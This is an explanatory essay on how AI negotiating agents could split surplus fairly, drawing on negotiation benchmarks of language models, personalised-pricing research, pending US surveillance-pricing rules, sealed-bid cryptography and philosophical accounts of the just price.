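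A refusal is informative only if the seller risks losing something by refusing. Suppose each refusal might end the talks, and that if it doesn't, the agent pays its estimate of the equal split. A seller who needs $20 gains $25 by accepting $45 now, or $52.50 if she refuses and the talks continue, so she refuses unless the risk of their ending is above about 52%. At a risk of 60%, sellers who need less than about $26 accept the $45 and all others refuse. A refusal then raises the agent's price only from $72.50 to $73.93, and the agent loses more than half its sales because talks end.

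This has the same problem as asking the seller for her reservation value, because anything she can do to change the estimate works like an answer. An estimate based only on other people's sales avoids this problem if the agent also ignores what she says and does during the negotiation. The price then works like a posted price, and the agent learns nothing about her in particular.

### What language models infer during a negotiation

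Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, TERMS-Bench, measures how well models make such inferences. Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations, as buyer or seller, against a program with a hidden reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed rules determined the program's prices and decisions, and GPT-5.2 only put them into words. In every round, the tested model also reported its beliefs about the three traits.

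The benchmark scores an estimated reservation value by dividing its error by the width of the permitted price range. On a range of $0 to $100, a guess of $55 for our seller would score 0.15 and move the equal split by $7.50. The overall score averages this error with the errors for urgency and stance. It ran from 0.212 for Grok 4.20, the most accurate model, to 0.271 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For every frontier model, the combined error in estimates about the other side stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, despite the additional offers and messages. Errors about stance, which doesn't affect an equal split, made up the largest part, so the estimates of reservation values may be better than the combined score suggests. Still, these results give little reason to expect that a longer conversation will produce a fairer price.

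All 13 models took a smaller share of the surplus when the program's messages reflected its stance than when they were neutral. The difference ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them behave erratically. A seller's tone could then change the price she gets for the bike even though it gives no information about her reservation value. The effect was weaker for all 11 models that the researchers retested with real products and Amazon price data, perhaps because a known price gave the models more reliable information.

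### What they do with a value they know

Since Zhang and colleagues know the program's rules, they can calculate what a perfect observer would believe after each round. In a further test, they gave models a summary of this belief, including the average and the 90% range for the reservation value. They then measured how much of the gap between a model's normal result and that of a near-optimal strategy the summary closed. It closed 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, but made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse.

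Revealing the true traits helped the stronger models much more. It closed a further 53% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 and 82% for Grok 4.20, and with it Claude Opus 4.7 outperformed the reference strategy. Most of these models' loss came from uncertainty that even a perfect observer would have had. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either kind of help because it could not turn the information into good offers.

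These tests ranked models by how much each won for itself, so the ranking is a poor guide for a buyer who wants an agent that splits the surplus equally. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, taking 69% of the available surplus on average. GPT-5.4 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro ranked near the bottom, although they averaged 53% and 52% and closed more than 99% of the possible deals. Those near-equal averages may still include deals that were lopsided in both directions.

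*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) examines knowledge of the other side's preferences instead of its reservation value. Two agents run by the model Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers scored each side's result from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal contract.

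| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer and hurt the seller. The models' written reasoning shows they understood the lists, but sellers used the information to offer buyers what they wanted and asked for little in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different warranties, buyers got their way in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers who gave way did not get a noticeably higher price. When both sides had to write down what they would give and what they wanted in exchange before each offer, the deals were no more efficient and more talks failed.

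In 123 trials with the same type of car, the final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price. This suggests that, for the bike, an agent's estimate matters most before the first offer. An agent that opens at $55 and plans to adjust later may never reach $72.50. The grocery trials by Miceli-Barone and colleagues also support this, since uninformed agents gained from extreme opening offers based on their prior guess.

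A standard can avoid some of these weaknesses by having the model estimate the reservation value, while ordinary software calculates the price and holds the agent to it. The price still depends on how accurate the estimate is, but the other side can no longer talk the agent out of the formula with a friendly message.

### Offers designed to find out

An agent can also choose its offers so that it learns something from the replies, which economists call screening. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested whether models do this when negotiating a supply contract. The buyer knows whether demand for a product will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. In theory, a seller who moves first should make an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer refuses, so that the seller learns the demand from the reply.

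In 2,160 negotiations, each between two copies of one of nine models, sellers who made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average. This is almost exactly the average of the high-demand and low-demand cases and suits neither. Buyers who made the first offer mostly revealed their demand, proposing 77.8 units when it was high and 41.6 when it was low. Some high-demand buyers tried to pass for low-demand ones. Liang and Xu found this behaviour in about 14% of a high-demand buyer's turns on average, compared with 1% for low-demand buyers.

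A version of the bike sale shows what screening would involve. Suppose the seller needs either $20 or $70, with equal probability. The average is still $45, and both sellers would accept $72.50, but that price is $12.50 too high for an equal split with one and $12.50 too low with the other. The agent could instead offer $60, the equal split for a seller who needs $20. If the seller refuses, the agent breaks off the talks 40% of the time and otherwise pays $85, the equal split for a seller who needs $70. The low-value seller gains $40 by accepting and only 0.6 × $65 = $39 on average by refusing, so she accepts. The high-value seller refuses because $60 is less than she needs, and she gets $85 if the talks go on.

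Every completed sale now splits the surplus equally, but 40% of deals with high-value sellers fall through, which lowers each side's average gain from $27.50 to $24.50. The agent also has to be willing to abandon a deal that is clearly worthwhile, and the seller has to believe that it will. Given how the models behaved in the supply contracts, an operator who wants screening should program it rather than rely on a model to work it out.

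Some models search for the other side's limit over several rounds. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025 or earlier. Sellers that opened far above their own minimum and conceded gradually earned the largest share of the surplus and reached agreement most often. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this strategy as price discrimination, or charging each buyer according to what that buyer will pay. An agent that finds the counterpart's limit through a sequence of offers can use it to propose an equal split or to leave the counterpart almost nothing.

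Training did not produce a fair negotiator either, nor was it intended to. The same researchers trained two small Qwen3 models on examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats the task and receives a reward for good results, then restored the lost deals but gave up part of the extra surplus. A simulator stores both reservation values, so a developer could reward an agent for reaching a deal near their midpoint, though none of these four studies tried this.

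Even without such training, the models in the supply contracts leaned towards equal shares. When the buyer's theoretical share of the surplus was 13%, buyers got 40%, and when it was 91%, they got 71%. The split also varied with the model's maker. When a model negotiated with itself, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A nearly equal division can therefore result from a model's habits rather than the values on either side, and another vendor's agent may divide the surplus differently.

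### Two fair agents that refuse each other

If the seller also has an agent, there are two estimates of the item's value to the buyer. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows that the two agents can then fail to trade even if they use the same fairness rule. In this model the item costs the seller nothing, so the surplus equals the item's value to the buyer, which neither agent knows exactly.

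Write S for the seller's agent's estimate of the item's worth to the buyer, and B for the buyer's agent's estimate. The seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share η of the surplus, so it asks for (1 − η)S. The buyer's agent demands a share σ, so it pays at most (1 − σ)B. They can trade only if

(1 − η)S ≤ (1 − σ)B, which is the same as S / B ≤ (1 − σ) / (1 − η).

If the estimates are equal, trade requires the promised share to be at least as large as the demanded one. If the shares are equal, trade fails whenever the seller's agent has the higher estimate.

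One of Xie's numerical examples, scaled up to dollars, shows how often this can happen. The item is worth either $50 or $150 to the buyer, with equal probability. Each agent receives news about which value is correct. The seller's agent's news is right 78% of the time and the buyer's agent's 72%. Both agents apply an equal split.

| News to the seller's agent | News to the buyer's agent | Price asked | Most the buyer's agent will pay | Result |
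|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | $64 | $61 | No deal |
| Good | Bad | $64 | $39 | No deal |
| Bad | Good | $36 | $61 | Deal |
| Bad | Bad | $36 | $39 | Deal |

Half of all sales fail, although every one was worth making. The first row is the most surprising, because better information on one side is enough to prevent the deal even when both agents receive good news. The seller's agent has the more reliable source, so it raises its estimate further, to $128, compared with $122 for the buyer's agent.

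In the second row, if the agents could pool their news, both would estimate $108 and settle at $54. The buyer's agent could also read the high asking price as a sign that the seller's agent has good news, but then the seller's agent would have a reason to ask for $64 whatever its news. Xie considers how verifiable evidence could help.

The bike sale needs a different condition, because each side knows its own value and estimates the other's. The buyer's agent pays at most the midpoint between the buyer's $100 limit and its estimate of the seller's value. The seller's agent accepts no less than the midpoint between the seller's $40 value and its estimate of the buyer's limit. They can trade only if the seller's agent overestimates the buyer's limit by no more than the buyer's agent overestimates the seller's value.

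Suppose the buyer's limit is $100 and the seller's value is $40, but the buyer's agent estimates the seller's value at $30 and the seller's agent estimates the buyer's limit at $110. The buyer's agent will pay at most (100 + 30) / 2 = $65, and the seller's agent will accept no less than (110 + 40) / 2 = $75. They lose a surplus of $60, even though each agent's records show that it asked for no more than half. If the two errors are independent and each is as likely to be too high as too low, such agents fail to agree half the time.

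A little tolerance solves most of this. If each agent accepts any price that gives its own side at least 40% of the surplus it estimates, the buyer's agent will pay up to $72 and the seller's agent will take $68. Any price between those figures gives the real seller 47% to 53%. With the true values of $40 and $100, the agents can still agree when their combined errors are as large as $30, whereas any combined error would prevent a deal if each insisted on exactly half.

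### Choosing a price under uncertainty

The agent still has to decide which figure to use. If it believes the other side's reservation value is between $20 and $70, it could use the average, the low end or the high end. It could also pick the price that keeps the worst-case surplus shares as close to one half as possible, about $78.

| Figure for the seller's value | Price | Sellers who accept | Buyer's average gain | Sellers' average gain | Seller's share when she accepts |
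|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end ($20) | $60 | 80% | $32 | $16 | 0% to 50% |
| Average ($45) | $72.50 | 100% | $27.50 | $27.50 | 8% to 66% |
| Closest worst-case shares | $78.18 | 100% | $21.82 | $33.18 | 27% to 73% |
| High end ($70) | $85 | 100% | $15 | $40 | 50% to 81% |

The average gains in the table count a refused offer as zero.

An agent with no interest in fairness would also choose $60, because that price maximises the buyer's average gain under this belief. No seller would get more than half the surplus, and one in five would refuse. Yet the low estimate behind this price can sound like prudence on behalf of the principal, so a standard that lets the agent choose its own degree of caution may restrain it very little.

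Erring in the seller's favor has the opposite effect. At a price of $85, every seller gets at least half the surplus, but the principal pays $12.50 more than with the average estimate. This may be right when underpaying would do serious harm, as with wages, but it is hard to justify for a used bike.

The average estimate suits a buyer's agent if fairness means equal gains over many purchases, but it equalises the gains here only because every seller accepts. If the buyer's limit were $80, the same formula would give a price of $62.50, and sellers who needed more than that would refuse. Those who accepted would gain $21.25 on average, while the buyer would gain only $17.50 per sale. To equalise the gains in completed sales, the agent has to average over only the sellers who will accept, which lowers the price to $60. Each side then gains $20 per sale on average, but another 5% of sellers drop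 out. With the belief used here, this correction matters whenever the buyer's limit is below $95.

The price of about $78 allows for the larger effect of an error when the surplus is small. It guarantees every seller at least 27% of the surplus, compared with 8% at the average estimate, and costs the principal $5.68 more. This price makes sense if the standard applies to the surplus shares in each deal. If the standard applies only to average gains, the rule does not require the extra payment to sellers.

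The agent could also accept any price from $60 to $85, since each is an equal split for some seller it considers possible. This flexibility helps when the seller's agent has a different estimate. If the seller's agent insists on $75, a buyer's agent that accepts only $72.50 loses the deal, while one that accepts the full range completes it by paying $2.50 more.

The better bargainer may push the price to whichever end of the range suits them. A buyer's agent free to choose will open at $60 and stop there if the seller agrees, and a seller who learns the range will hold out for $85. One remedy is for the agent to open at $72.50 and use the range only to judge the seller's replies. This protects the seller from a low opening, but a stubborn seller could still make the principal pay too much, so the upper limit should be well below $85 unless the seller gives a reason for going higher.

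Xie reaches a similar view of what a buyer's agent should demand. A higher required share protects the principal from paying too much, but it also makes the agent refuse more good deals when its estimate is noisy. Xie recommends setting a fixed spending limit and letting the agent accept automatically when it is confident. When it isn't, it should request specific evidence, and refer the decision to the principal only if the amount at stake outweighs the delay. For the bike, the agent might accept anything up to $77.50 and ask for the dealer's offer in writing before going higher. The highest price the agent could justify is at most $12.50 above the average estimate, which is too little to warrant interrupting the principal. In a salary negotiation, the same uncertainty could be worth thousands of dollars a year, so the agent should stop and ask.

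## What the estimate costs the counterpart in privacy and bargaining power

If a buyer values an item at $100 and its agent knows the seller would take $40, the agent can offer $70, which splits the surplus equally, or $41, which leaves the seller $1 of it. Both prices depend on knowing the seller's minimum, so a better estimate of that minimum makes an equal split more accurate but also makes it easier for the agent to take almost all the surplus.

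The two uses are not equally profitable. Suppose again that the agent thinks the seller's value is equally likely to be anything from $20 to $70. A principal who wants an equal split gains $27.50 on average by paying every seller $72.50. If the agent could learn each seller's value and pay the exact midpoint, each sale would be split evenly, but the principal's average gain would still be $27.50.

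A principal who wants the lowest price gains $32 on average by offering every seller $60. If the agent learned each seller's value and paid a dollar more than that, the principal's average gain would rise to $54, and the sellers' would fall from $16 to $1. Exact knowledge is therefore worth $22 a bike to this buyer. If money is the motive, demand for accurate estimates will come mostly from buyers who don't intend to share the gains.

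### What the seller stands to lose

Most directly, the estimate weakens the seller's bargaining power in the current sale, which could cost the seller up to $29 here. An instruction to split equally protects the seller only while the agent alone controls the price. If the principal can read the agent's notes, he can cancel the instruction and offer $41 himself.

Estimating the seller's lowest price can also intrude on her privacy. The figure of $40 reveals little by itself, but the facts behind it may include that she is ill, behind on her rent or leaving her flat on Friday. She may object to a stranger's software working this out, even if it then pays her $70. Asking for her lowest price is less intrusive in this respect, because she needn't give any reasons. Her answer will probably be too high, though, so whoever sets a standard has to weigh that inaccuracy against the intrusion of inferring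 the price.

The estimate can also hurt the seller in later negotiations. If the buyer backs out after his agent has estimated the seller's reservation value at $40, the next buyer may use an agent from the same provider, which could reuse the estimate and open at $41. Sellers who expect this have more reason to hide their values, so reuse also makes current estimates less accurate.

A continuing relationship gives the weaker side some protection. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester in which customers who had recently paid more for an item placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months if they saw deeper discounts on it. In Xie's own model, asking for more than the buyer's agent considers acceptable harms future trade even if the agent refuses, because the offer reveals a willingness to exploit. The harm occurs only if the agent can tell who made the offer and recognise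 them later, so someone selling one bike to a stranger can't count on this protection.

### A company that estimated its customers' limits

The clearest evidence of how such estimates affect the other side comes from personalised pricing, where a company uses data about each customer to set that customer's price. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), Dubé and Misra worked with ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service that was charging small firms $99 a month. The roles in the bike sale are reversed here, with the seller estimating the buyers' maximums.

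In September 2015, ZipRecruiter quoted randomly chosen prices to 7,866 new customers. Dubé and Misra used the results to model how each firm's response to price depended on the details it gave at registration, such as its location, the type of job and the benefits it offered. They calculated the most profitable single price and the most profitable price for each firm.

| Pricing | Monthly price | Expected revenue per potential customer | Total customer surplus compared with the single price |
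|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 | |
| Personalised | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | −25% |
| Personalised, with a cap | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | −2% |

Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price, $327. Even so, 63% of the firms, mostly smaller ones, would have paid less than that. The losses fell on a minority who were willing to pay a lot.

The company tested the capped version on new customers that autumn. It earned $41.59 per potential customer, against $37.79 at a single price of $249 and $22.57 at the old price of $99. The model had predicted these figures closely. The difference in earnings between the personalised prices and the $249 price was not quite statistically significant. The surplus figures are predictions, since nobody can directly observe what a customer would have paid.

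How harmful personalised pricing looks depends on which price it is compared with. Every uncapped personalised price was above the original $99. Compared with the $249 that ZipRecruiter adopted, the capped prices reduced customer surplus by 11%, not 2%. Dubé and Misra also found that personalised pricing is better than the $327 price if enough weight is given to the customers who gain least.

If serving another customer costs the company nothing, uncapped personalised prices brought the company and its customers closer to an equal split of the combined gain, raising the company's share from about 29% at the single price to 39%. But they also reduced the combined gain by about 12%. Some firms faced prices in the thousands, and an average share can't show whether a particular customer was treated fairly.

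Personalised pricing based on these estimates earned only 30% of what ZipRecruiter could have earned by knowing the exact maximum each customer would pay, so better estimates could cause much larger losses than these.

### What the law requires so far

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) on 19 August 2026. The FTC notes that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright. It proposes to treat the practice as probably unfair or deceptive where consumers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price and the business does not clearly disclose that the price is personalised, on what basis, and from what types of data.

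Several of the FTC's examples involve guesses about a reservation value. A hotel charges more because it infers from its data that the guest is travelling to a funeral. A retailer charges more for a security camera because it learns from court filings that the customer was recently a crime victim. A ride-share company charges more because the user has no competing apps on their phone, in effect estimating that the user has no outside option.

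The proposed statement would not bind the FTC or anyone else, and the FTC would still have to prove a breach of existing law in each case. The FTC (2026) extended the public comment period to 25 September, and the statement appears still to be a proposal as of early December. It leaves open whether personalised pricing can be unfair when the business fully discloses it. That question matters for the bike because telling the seller that the agent has estimated her minimum would warn her but would not make the agent pay her more than $41.

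On 28 October the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, to explain how they set individual prices and, in some cases, pay. Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, reports that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, wants consumers to know whether firms use personal data to find the most a customer will pay and the least a worker will accept. The bike buyer's agent is trying to estimate that second kind of figure, the least the other side will accept. The orders are part of a market study and imply no finding of wrongdoing, as James (2026) explains in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. The companies have 45 days to respond, so most answers should arrive around mid-December.

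A Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard five witnesses at its hearing *Your Data, Their Profit* (2026) on 4 August 2026. Senators from both parties largely agreed that Congress should act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate Judiciary Hearing Reveals Bipartisan Support for Federal Action* (2026). White's *US Senate Judiciary unpacks potential paths to address surveillance pricing* also records the opposing argument that personalised prices can let price-sensitive customers buy things they couldn't otherwise afford. ZipRecruiter's smaller customers are an example.

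The states have moved faster:

- **New York:** businesses must tell customers when a personalised algorithm sets the price. The law took effect in November 2025, according to California Insider's *What to Know About Surveillance Pricing as States Crack Down on Usage* (2026). State lawmakers have since passed a stricter bill, which was not yet law when Greenberg Traurig published *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*.
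- **Maryland:** since 1 October 2026, certain food retailers and delivery services may not use personal data to set a higher price for a specific consumer (Venable's *Maryland Leads Wave of State Surveillance Pricing Regulation*, 2026).
- **Connecticut and New Jersey:** both enacted laws in 2026, as FPF's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) records. Connecticut's governor signed that state's ban on individualised prices based on shoppers' data on 4 June, according to EPIC's *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026).

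These laws mainly concern businesses selling to consumers. A private seller facing a buyer's agent is in the opposite position, so a standard for such agents can't simply rely on them.

### Agents that reveal their own limits

If the seller also uses an agent, that agent may reveal her limit without anyone having to estimate it. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents over a chair, a lease and a job. The agent that claimed the most value did so partly by inducing other agents to reveal their bargaining positions.

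That agent did not win the competition, because the scoring also counted the impression each agent left on its counterparts, where it ranked in the bottom 4%. The best all-round agent had instructions to prepare thoroughly and not to reveal its preparation to the other side. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old. The competition therefore shows that agents can reveal their limits in this way, but provides little evidence of how often current agents would.

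The safest protection is to keep the seller's limit away from the model that writes the messages. Ordinary software can store the $40 limit, check each offer against it, and send the model only the decision to accept or reject. No message can then get the model to reveal the number.

The software's replies can still reveal information about the seller's limit. If it answers hypothetical questions, the buyer's agent can ask whether she would take $50, then $25, then $37.50. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven answers narrow a range of $100 to less than a dollar. Answering only binding offers prevents this, but a patient buyer could still start at $1 and add a dollar at a time until the software accepts at $40. The software therefore also needs a cap on the number of offers it will consider, or a minimum price well above the seller's limit.

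### Restricting what the buyer's agent may use

A standard could allow the agent to use only information that the seller volunteered for this deal. The words "for this deal" matter because information volunteered for one purpose can also be used to set a price. ZipRecruiter's customers volunteered everything the company used to price its service, but the company also needed those details to match them with job applicants. Under this standard, if the bike seller mentions that she is moving on Friday, the agent may use that to arrange collection but not to lower its offer.

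Using less data does not reliably help the counterpart. Dubé and Misra simulated 62 combinations of the data ZipRecruiter held. Every combination left customers with less total surplus than the best single price did, and some restricted combinations left them with less than using all the data did. The main reason to limit the data is therefore privacy.

Letting sellers withhold their offers also has a weakness, because the agent can treat silence as evidence of a low offer. Suppose keeping the bike is worth nothing to any seller, dealers' offers are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $80, and the agent pays $50 plus half of any offer the seller documents. It pays sellers who show nothing $70, based on the average offer of $40. Sellers with offers above $40 will show them. If the agent then infers that the silent sellers' offers average $20, it will pay them $60, and everyone with an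 offer above $20 will want to show it. This continues until the agent treats silence as proof that a seller has no offer, and the seller with the $40 offer has to show it to get her $70.

A standard can prevent this by fixing the price for silent sellers at $70, whatever the buyer could infer from their silence. Sellers with offers above $40 will still show them, so the average price rises from $70 to $75. The buyer pays that extra $5 on average to let the other sellers keep their circumstances private.

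Another safeguard lets the agent use its estimate only to improve the seller's terms. If sellers' reservation values range from $20 to $70, the agent would offer every seller at least $72.50, and more to one who seems to need more than $45. Nothing it learned about our seller's rent could bring her offer below that. If the agent's estimates were exact, the safeguard would cost the principal about $3 more per bike on average.

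The protection depends on how the starting price is set. If the operator starts at $60, the agent can describe every increase up to $72.50 as a favour. The starting price should therefore come from data about other sellers, and the agent should fix it before looking at this seller. Lawmakers face the same problem, because if a law exempts discounts, a shop can raise its listed price and use personal data to decide who gets a discount. InfoLawGroup's *Making Sense of New Surveillance, Dynamic, and Algorithmic Pricing Laws* lists discounts as covered in Connecticut, not covered in Maryland and unclear in New York.

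A weaker version limits how far an estimate can move the price against the counterpart. ZipRecruiter's managers imposed the $499 cap partly because they feared that higher prices would create ill will. The cap removed most of the customers' predicted loss and still left the company with an 8% gain in profit. Dubé and Misra don't claim that caps would work as well elsewhere, but the result suggests that a crude limit can prevent much of the harm. The equivalent for the bike would be a minimum offer of perhaps $60 to any seller, however little the agent thinks she needs.

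None of these rules keeps the agent from learning about the seller, and they restrict later use only if they explicitly cover it. Deleting the estimate after the sale is meant to close that gap. But the buyer will remember that he paid $70 and that his limit was $100. If he also knows that the agent split the surplus equally, he can recover her minimum:

2 × 70 − 100 = $40.

Deletion works better when the sale falls through, because there is no price to calculate from. The seller also needs deletion most in that case, since she still has a bike to sell.

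### Sealed limits and what the price reveals

To keep their limits private during the talks, both sides can give them to a neutral third party, which checks whether a deal is possible and announces a price. The buyer can't use the seller's $40 limit to offer $41, because he doesn't know that limit until the price is fixed. The third party knows both limits, so it has to be trustworthy and secure.

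Even a perfectly discreet third party can't keep the limits secret under an equal split, because the price reveals them. The buyer can find the seller's limit with the calculation above, and the seller can reverse it to find the buyer's $100. If the parties shaded their figures, the price reveals only the shaded ones, but anyone who knows how people shade can make a fair guess at the true ones.

The submissions also have to be binding. Otherwise the buyer's agent could enter a false limit of $50, see a price of $45, work out that the seller's minimum is $40, and withdraw.

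Other ways of setting the price reveal less:

| What the third party announces | Result for the bike | What the buyer learns about the seller's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Exact midpoint | $70 | It is $40 |
| Midpoint rounded to the nearest $10 | $70 | It is between $30 and $50 |
| Random price between the two limits | For example, $70 | It is at most $70 |
| Only whether a deal is possible | Yes | It is at most $100 |

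The price that divides the surplus exactly reveals more than any of the alternatives. Rounding it moves the price by no more than $5, but when the surplus is below $10, either side might refuse the rounded price. A random price is fair ex ante because it gives each side half the surplus on average, but in a particular sale it could be $41 or $99. Announcing only that a deal is possible protects the seller best, but leaves both sides to haggle over the whole $60. A posted price of $50 needs no third party and reveals only that she would accept $50, but it gives her just $10 of the surplus.

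Cryptography can remove the need to trust a single third party. In secure multiparty computation, several computers calculate a result together from figures none of them can read. Suppose three operators work with numbers from 0 to 999, starting again at 0 after 999. The seller splits her $40 limit into 613, 208 and 219, which add up to 1,040 and so to 40. The buyer splits his $100 limit into 357, 902 and 841. Each operator receives one number from each side and adds the two, which gives 970, 110 and 60. These add up to 1,140 and so to 140, and half of that is the $70 price. Each operator has seen only two numbers that look random. Checking that the buyer's limit is above the seller's takes more steps, but the operators can also do this without seeing the limits.

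*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft et al., 2009) describes a January 2008 auction with secret bids, in which about 1,200 Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beets for Danisco, the country's only sugar-beet processor. The bids would have revealed how productive each farm was, and Danisco could have used that knowledge when it next negotiated with the farmers. The farmers therefore did not want Danisco to run the auction, and an outside auctioneer would have been expensive. Instead, Danisco, the growers' association and a research project each ran one of three servers. No server could read a bid alone, although any two together could have. The calculation took about half an hour, and the farmers traded rights to about 25,000 tonnes of beets.

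The auction protected the farmers against reuse of their bids, a risk that deletion handles badly. It worked because the result, a single market price based on some 1,200 bids, revealed very little about any one farm. In the bike sale, the price depends on only two limits. Encrypting them hides them from the operators, but the buyer and seller can each work out the other's limit from their own and the $70 price.

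An encrypted calculation that returns only yes or no avoids this. Xie points out that a protocol can compare an offer with a buyer's sealed spending limit without revealing the limit. The bike seller could have the buyer's $70 offer checked against her sealed minimum in the same way. The buyer would then learn only that $70 is enough, unless his agent had already worked out her $40 minimum to arrive at the offer.

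## Using market prices, past prices or the offers themselves as stand-ins

The estimates and sealed comparisons all depend on the seller's $40. A standard can avoid using that number by comparing the deal with a reference price, an observable price that stands in for the fair one. For example, similar folding bikes may have sold on the site for $60, the agent may have bought the same model last month for $65, or the two sides may have already made offers of $50 and $90. The agent can look up these figures without learning how badly the seller needs the money.

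Market prices, past prices and offers don't measure the surplus. At $60 the seller gains $20 and the buyer gains $40, the same division as when the agent wrongly guessed that she would take $20. Someone who defends a reference price therefore has to argue either that it usually splits the surplus almost equally or that a fair price doesn't depend on how the surplus is split.

### The price in a competitive market

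According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), Thomas Aquinas seems to have equated the just price with the prevailing market price, and John Locke did so explicitly. Locke thought a fair price could depend on general supply and demand, but not on one buyer's emergency. A merchant could fairly charge more for corn in Dunkirk, where people were close to famine, than in Ostend, where conditions were normal. But if anchors usually sold for £100, it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000.

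Alan Wertheimer gave this idea its modern form in a 1996 book on exploitation. Real markets can be distorted, so he used a hypothetical one in which many informed buyers and sellers trade without undue pressure. The price they would reach doesn't let either side profit from the other's poor judgement or particular vulnerability. Wertheimer claimed only that this price may well be non-exploitative, even if it isn't just, all things considered.

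Richard explains the reasoning in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* with Wertheimer's example of a motorist stranded in a snowstorm. The motorist would pay up to 100 denarii for a rescue, and a lone rescuer could charge all of it. If a second rescuer turns up, the price falls to 50, the least that either would accept, and neither can exploit the motorist. The motorist then keeps the entire 50-denarii surplus from the rescue, whereas an equal split would have set the price at 75.

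The same thought experiment gives opposite answers for the bike, depending on who is added. Competition pushes the price down to $40 if a second seller arrives with an identical bike and the same $40 offer from the dealer, but up to $100 if a second buyer arrives with a limit of $100. A standard that refers to a hypothetical market therefore has to specify who is in it. In practice, it would probably use recent sales of comparable bikes, which is where the $60 comes from.

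The best argument for a market price comes from cases where an equal split gives an absurd answer. Suppose someone sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker lost in the desert who values staying alive at $1 million. The hiker gets 99.9% of the surplus, and an equal split would have let the seller charge about $500,000. Most people would still say the seller exploited the hiker. A defender of the equal split can reply that the seller had a duty to rescue the hiker, so the gains shouldn't be measured against a baseline in which the hiker dies.

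That reply doesn't help with milder needs. A market price protects both buyers and sellers from getting a worse deal because of their own bad luck. If the bike buyer starts a job tomorrow that he can't reach without a bike, his limit might be $400, and he would pay $220 under an equal split but still only $60 at the market price. A seller who would otherwise pay $20 to have the bike taken away would get only $40 from an equal split with the original buyer, but $60 at the market price.

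A market price also treats customers alike. *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge in Sweatshop Labor* (Kuyumcuoğlu, 2023) contrasts Wertheimer's test with a proposal by Sollars and Englander, who place the fair price halfway between the two reservation values, mainly for ease of exposition. Under their rule, a company that makes huge profits from its workers owes them more than a small firm that barely covers its costs. Similarly, if the gain were split equally within each deal, bike buyers with limits of $100 and $70 would pay our seller $70 and $55, whereas both would pay a market price of $60.

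### Objections to the competitive price

Kuyumcuoğlu reports Ruth Sample's objection that Wertheimer never explains why the market price should count as fair. Where many workers compete for jobs with few employers, the competitive wage can be very low and still pass his test. Jeremy Snyder adds that such a wage may not cover the workers' basic needs. Wertheimer could answer that the low wage results from something other than exploitation, such as a famine, a corrupt government or a history of colonisation. That defends his definition of exploitation, but it does little to help someone writing a standard for wages, because an agent that hired at the market rate would still meet the standard.

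Removing all pressure and ignorance from the imagined market also goes too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who forgot their lunch and will pay more for a sandwich. The seller hasn't wronged them by charging more. Professors likewise earn money from knowing more than their students. Pressure seems to make a price unfair when it is severe or when someone created it unjustly, so the test depends on a prior view of what is just, which sales data can't supply.

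Labour markets have high transaction costs, and Richard argues that these can keep workers from ever reaching a fairer wage that is available even at the market equilibrium. This challenges the claim that competition leaves no fairer price available, which assumes that rivals would already be offering a fairer wage if employers could afford one.

The market price also depends on which market is used. Kuyumcuoğlu points out that a single imagined world market for garment workers could produce a lower wage in densely populated Manhattan than in a Bangladeshi city with far fewer people. Locke used the market where the sale takes place. That works for corn, but a buyer's agent that searches several cities can choose whichever local price suits it, so a standard has to specify the area in advance.

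### How close the market price comes to an equal split

Suppose both sides could trade with someone else at the market price. If the buyer could get a comparable bike for $60 plus $5 worth of searching, his limit for this one falls from $100 to $65. If the seller could find another buyer at $60 with $5 worth of effort, her minimum rises from $40 to $55. The surplus is now $10, and a price of $60 splits it equally.

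Write m for the market price and k₁ and k₂ for what it would cost the buyer and the seller to find another deal. The buyer's reservation value is then m + k₁ and the seller's is m − k₂, so the equal split is

p = m + (k₁ − k₂) / 2.

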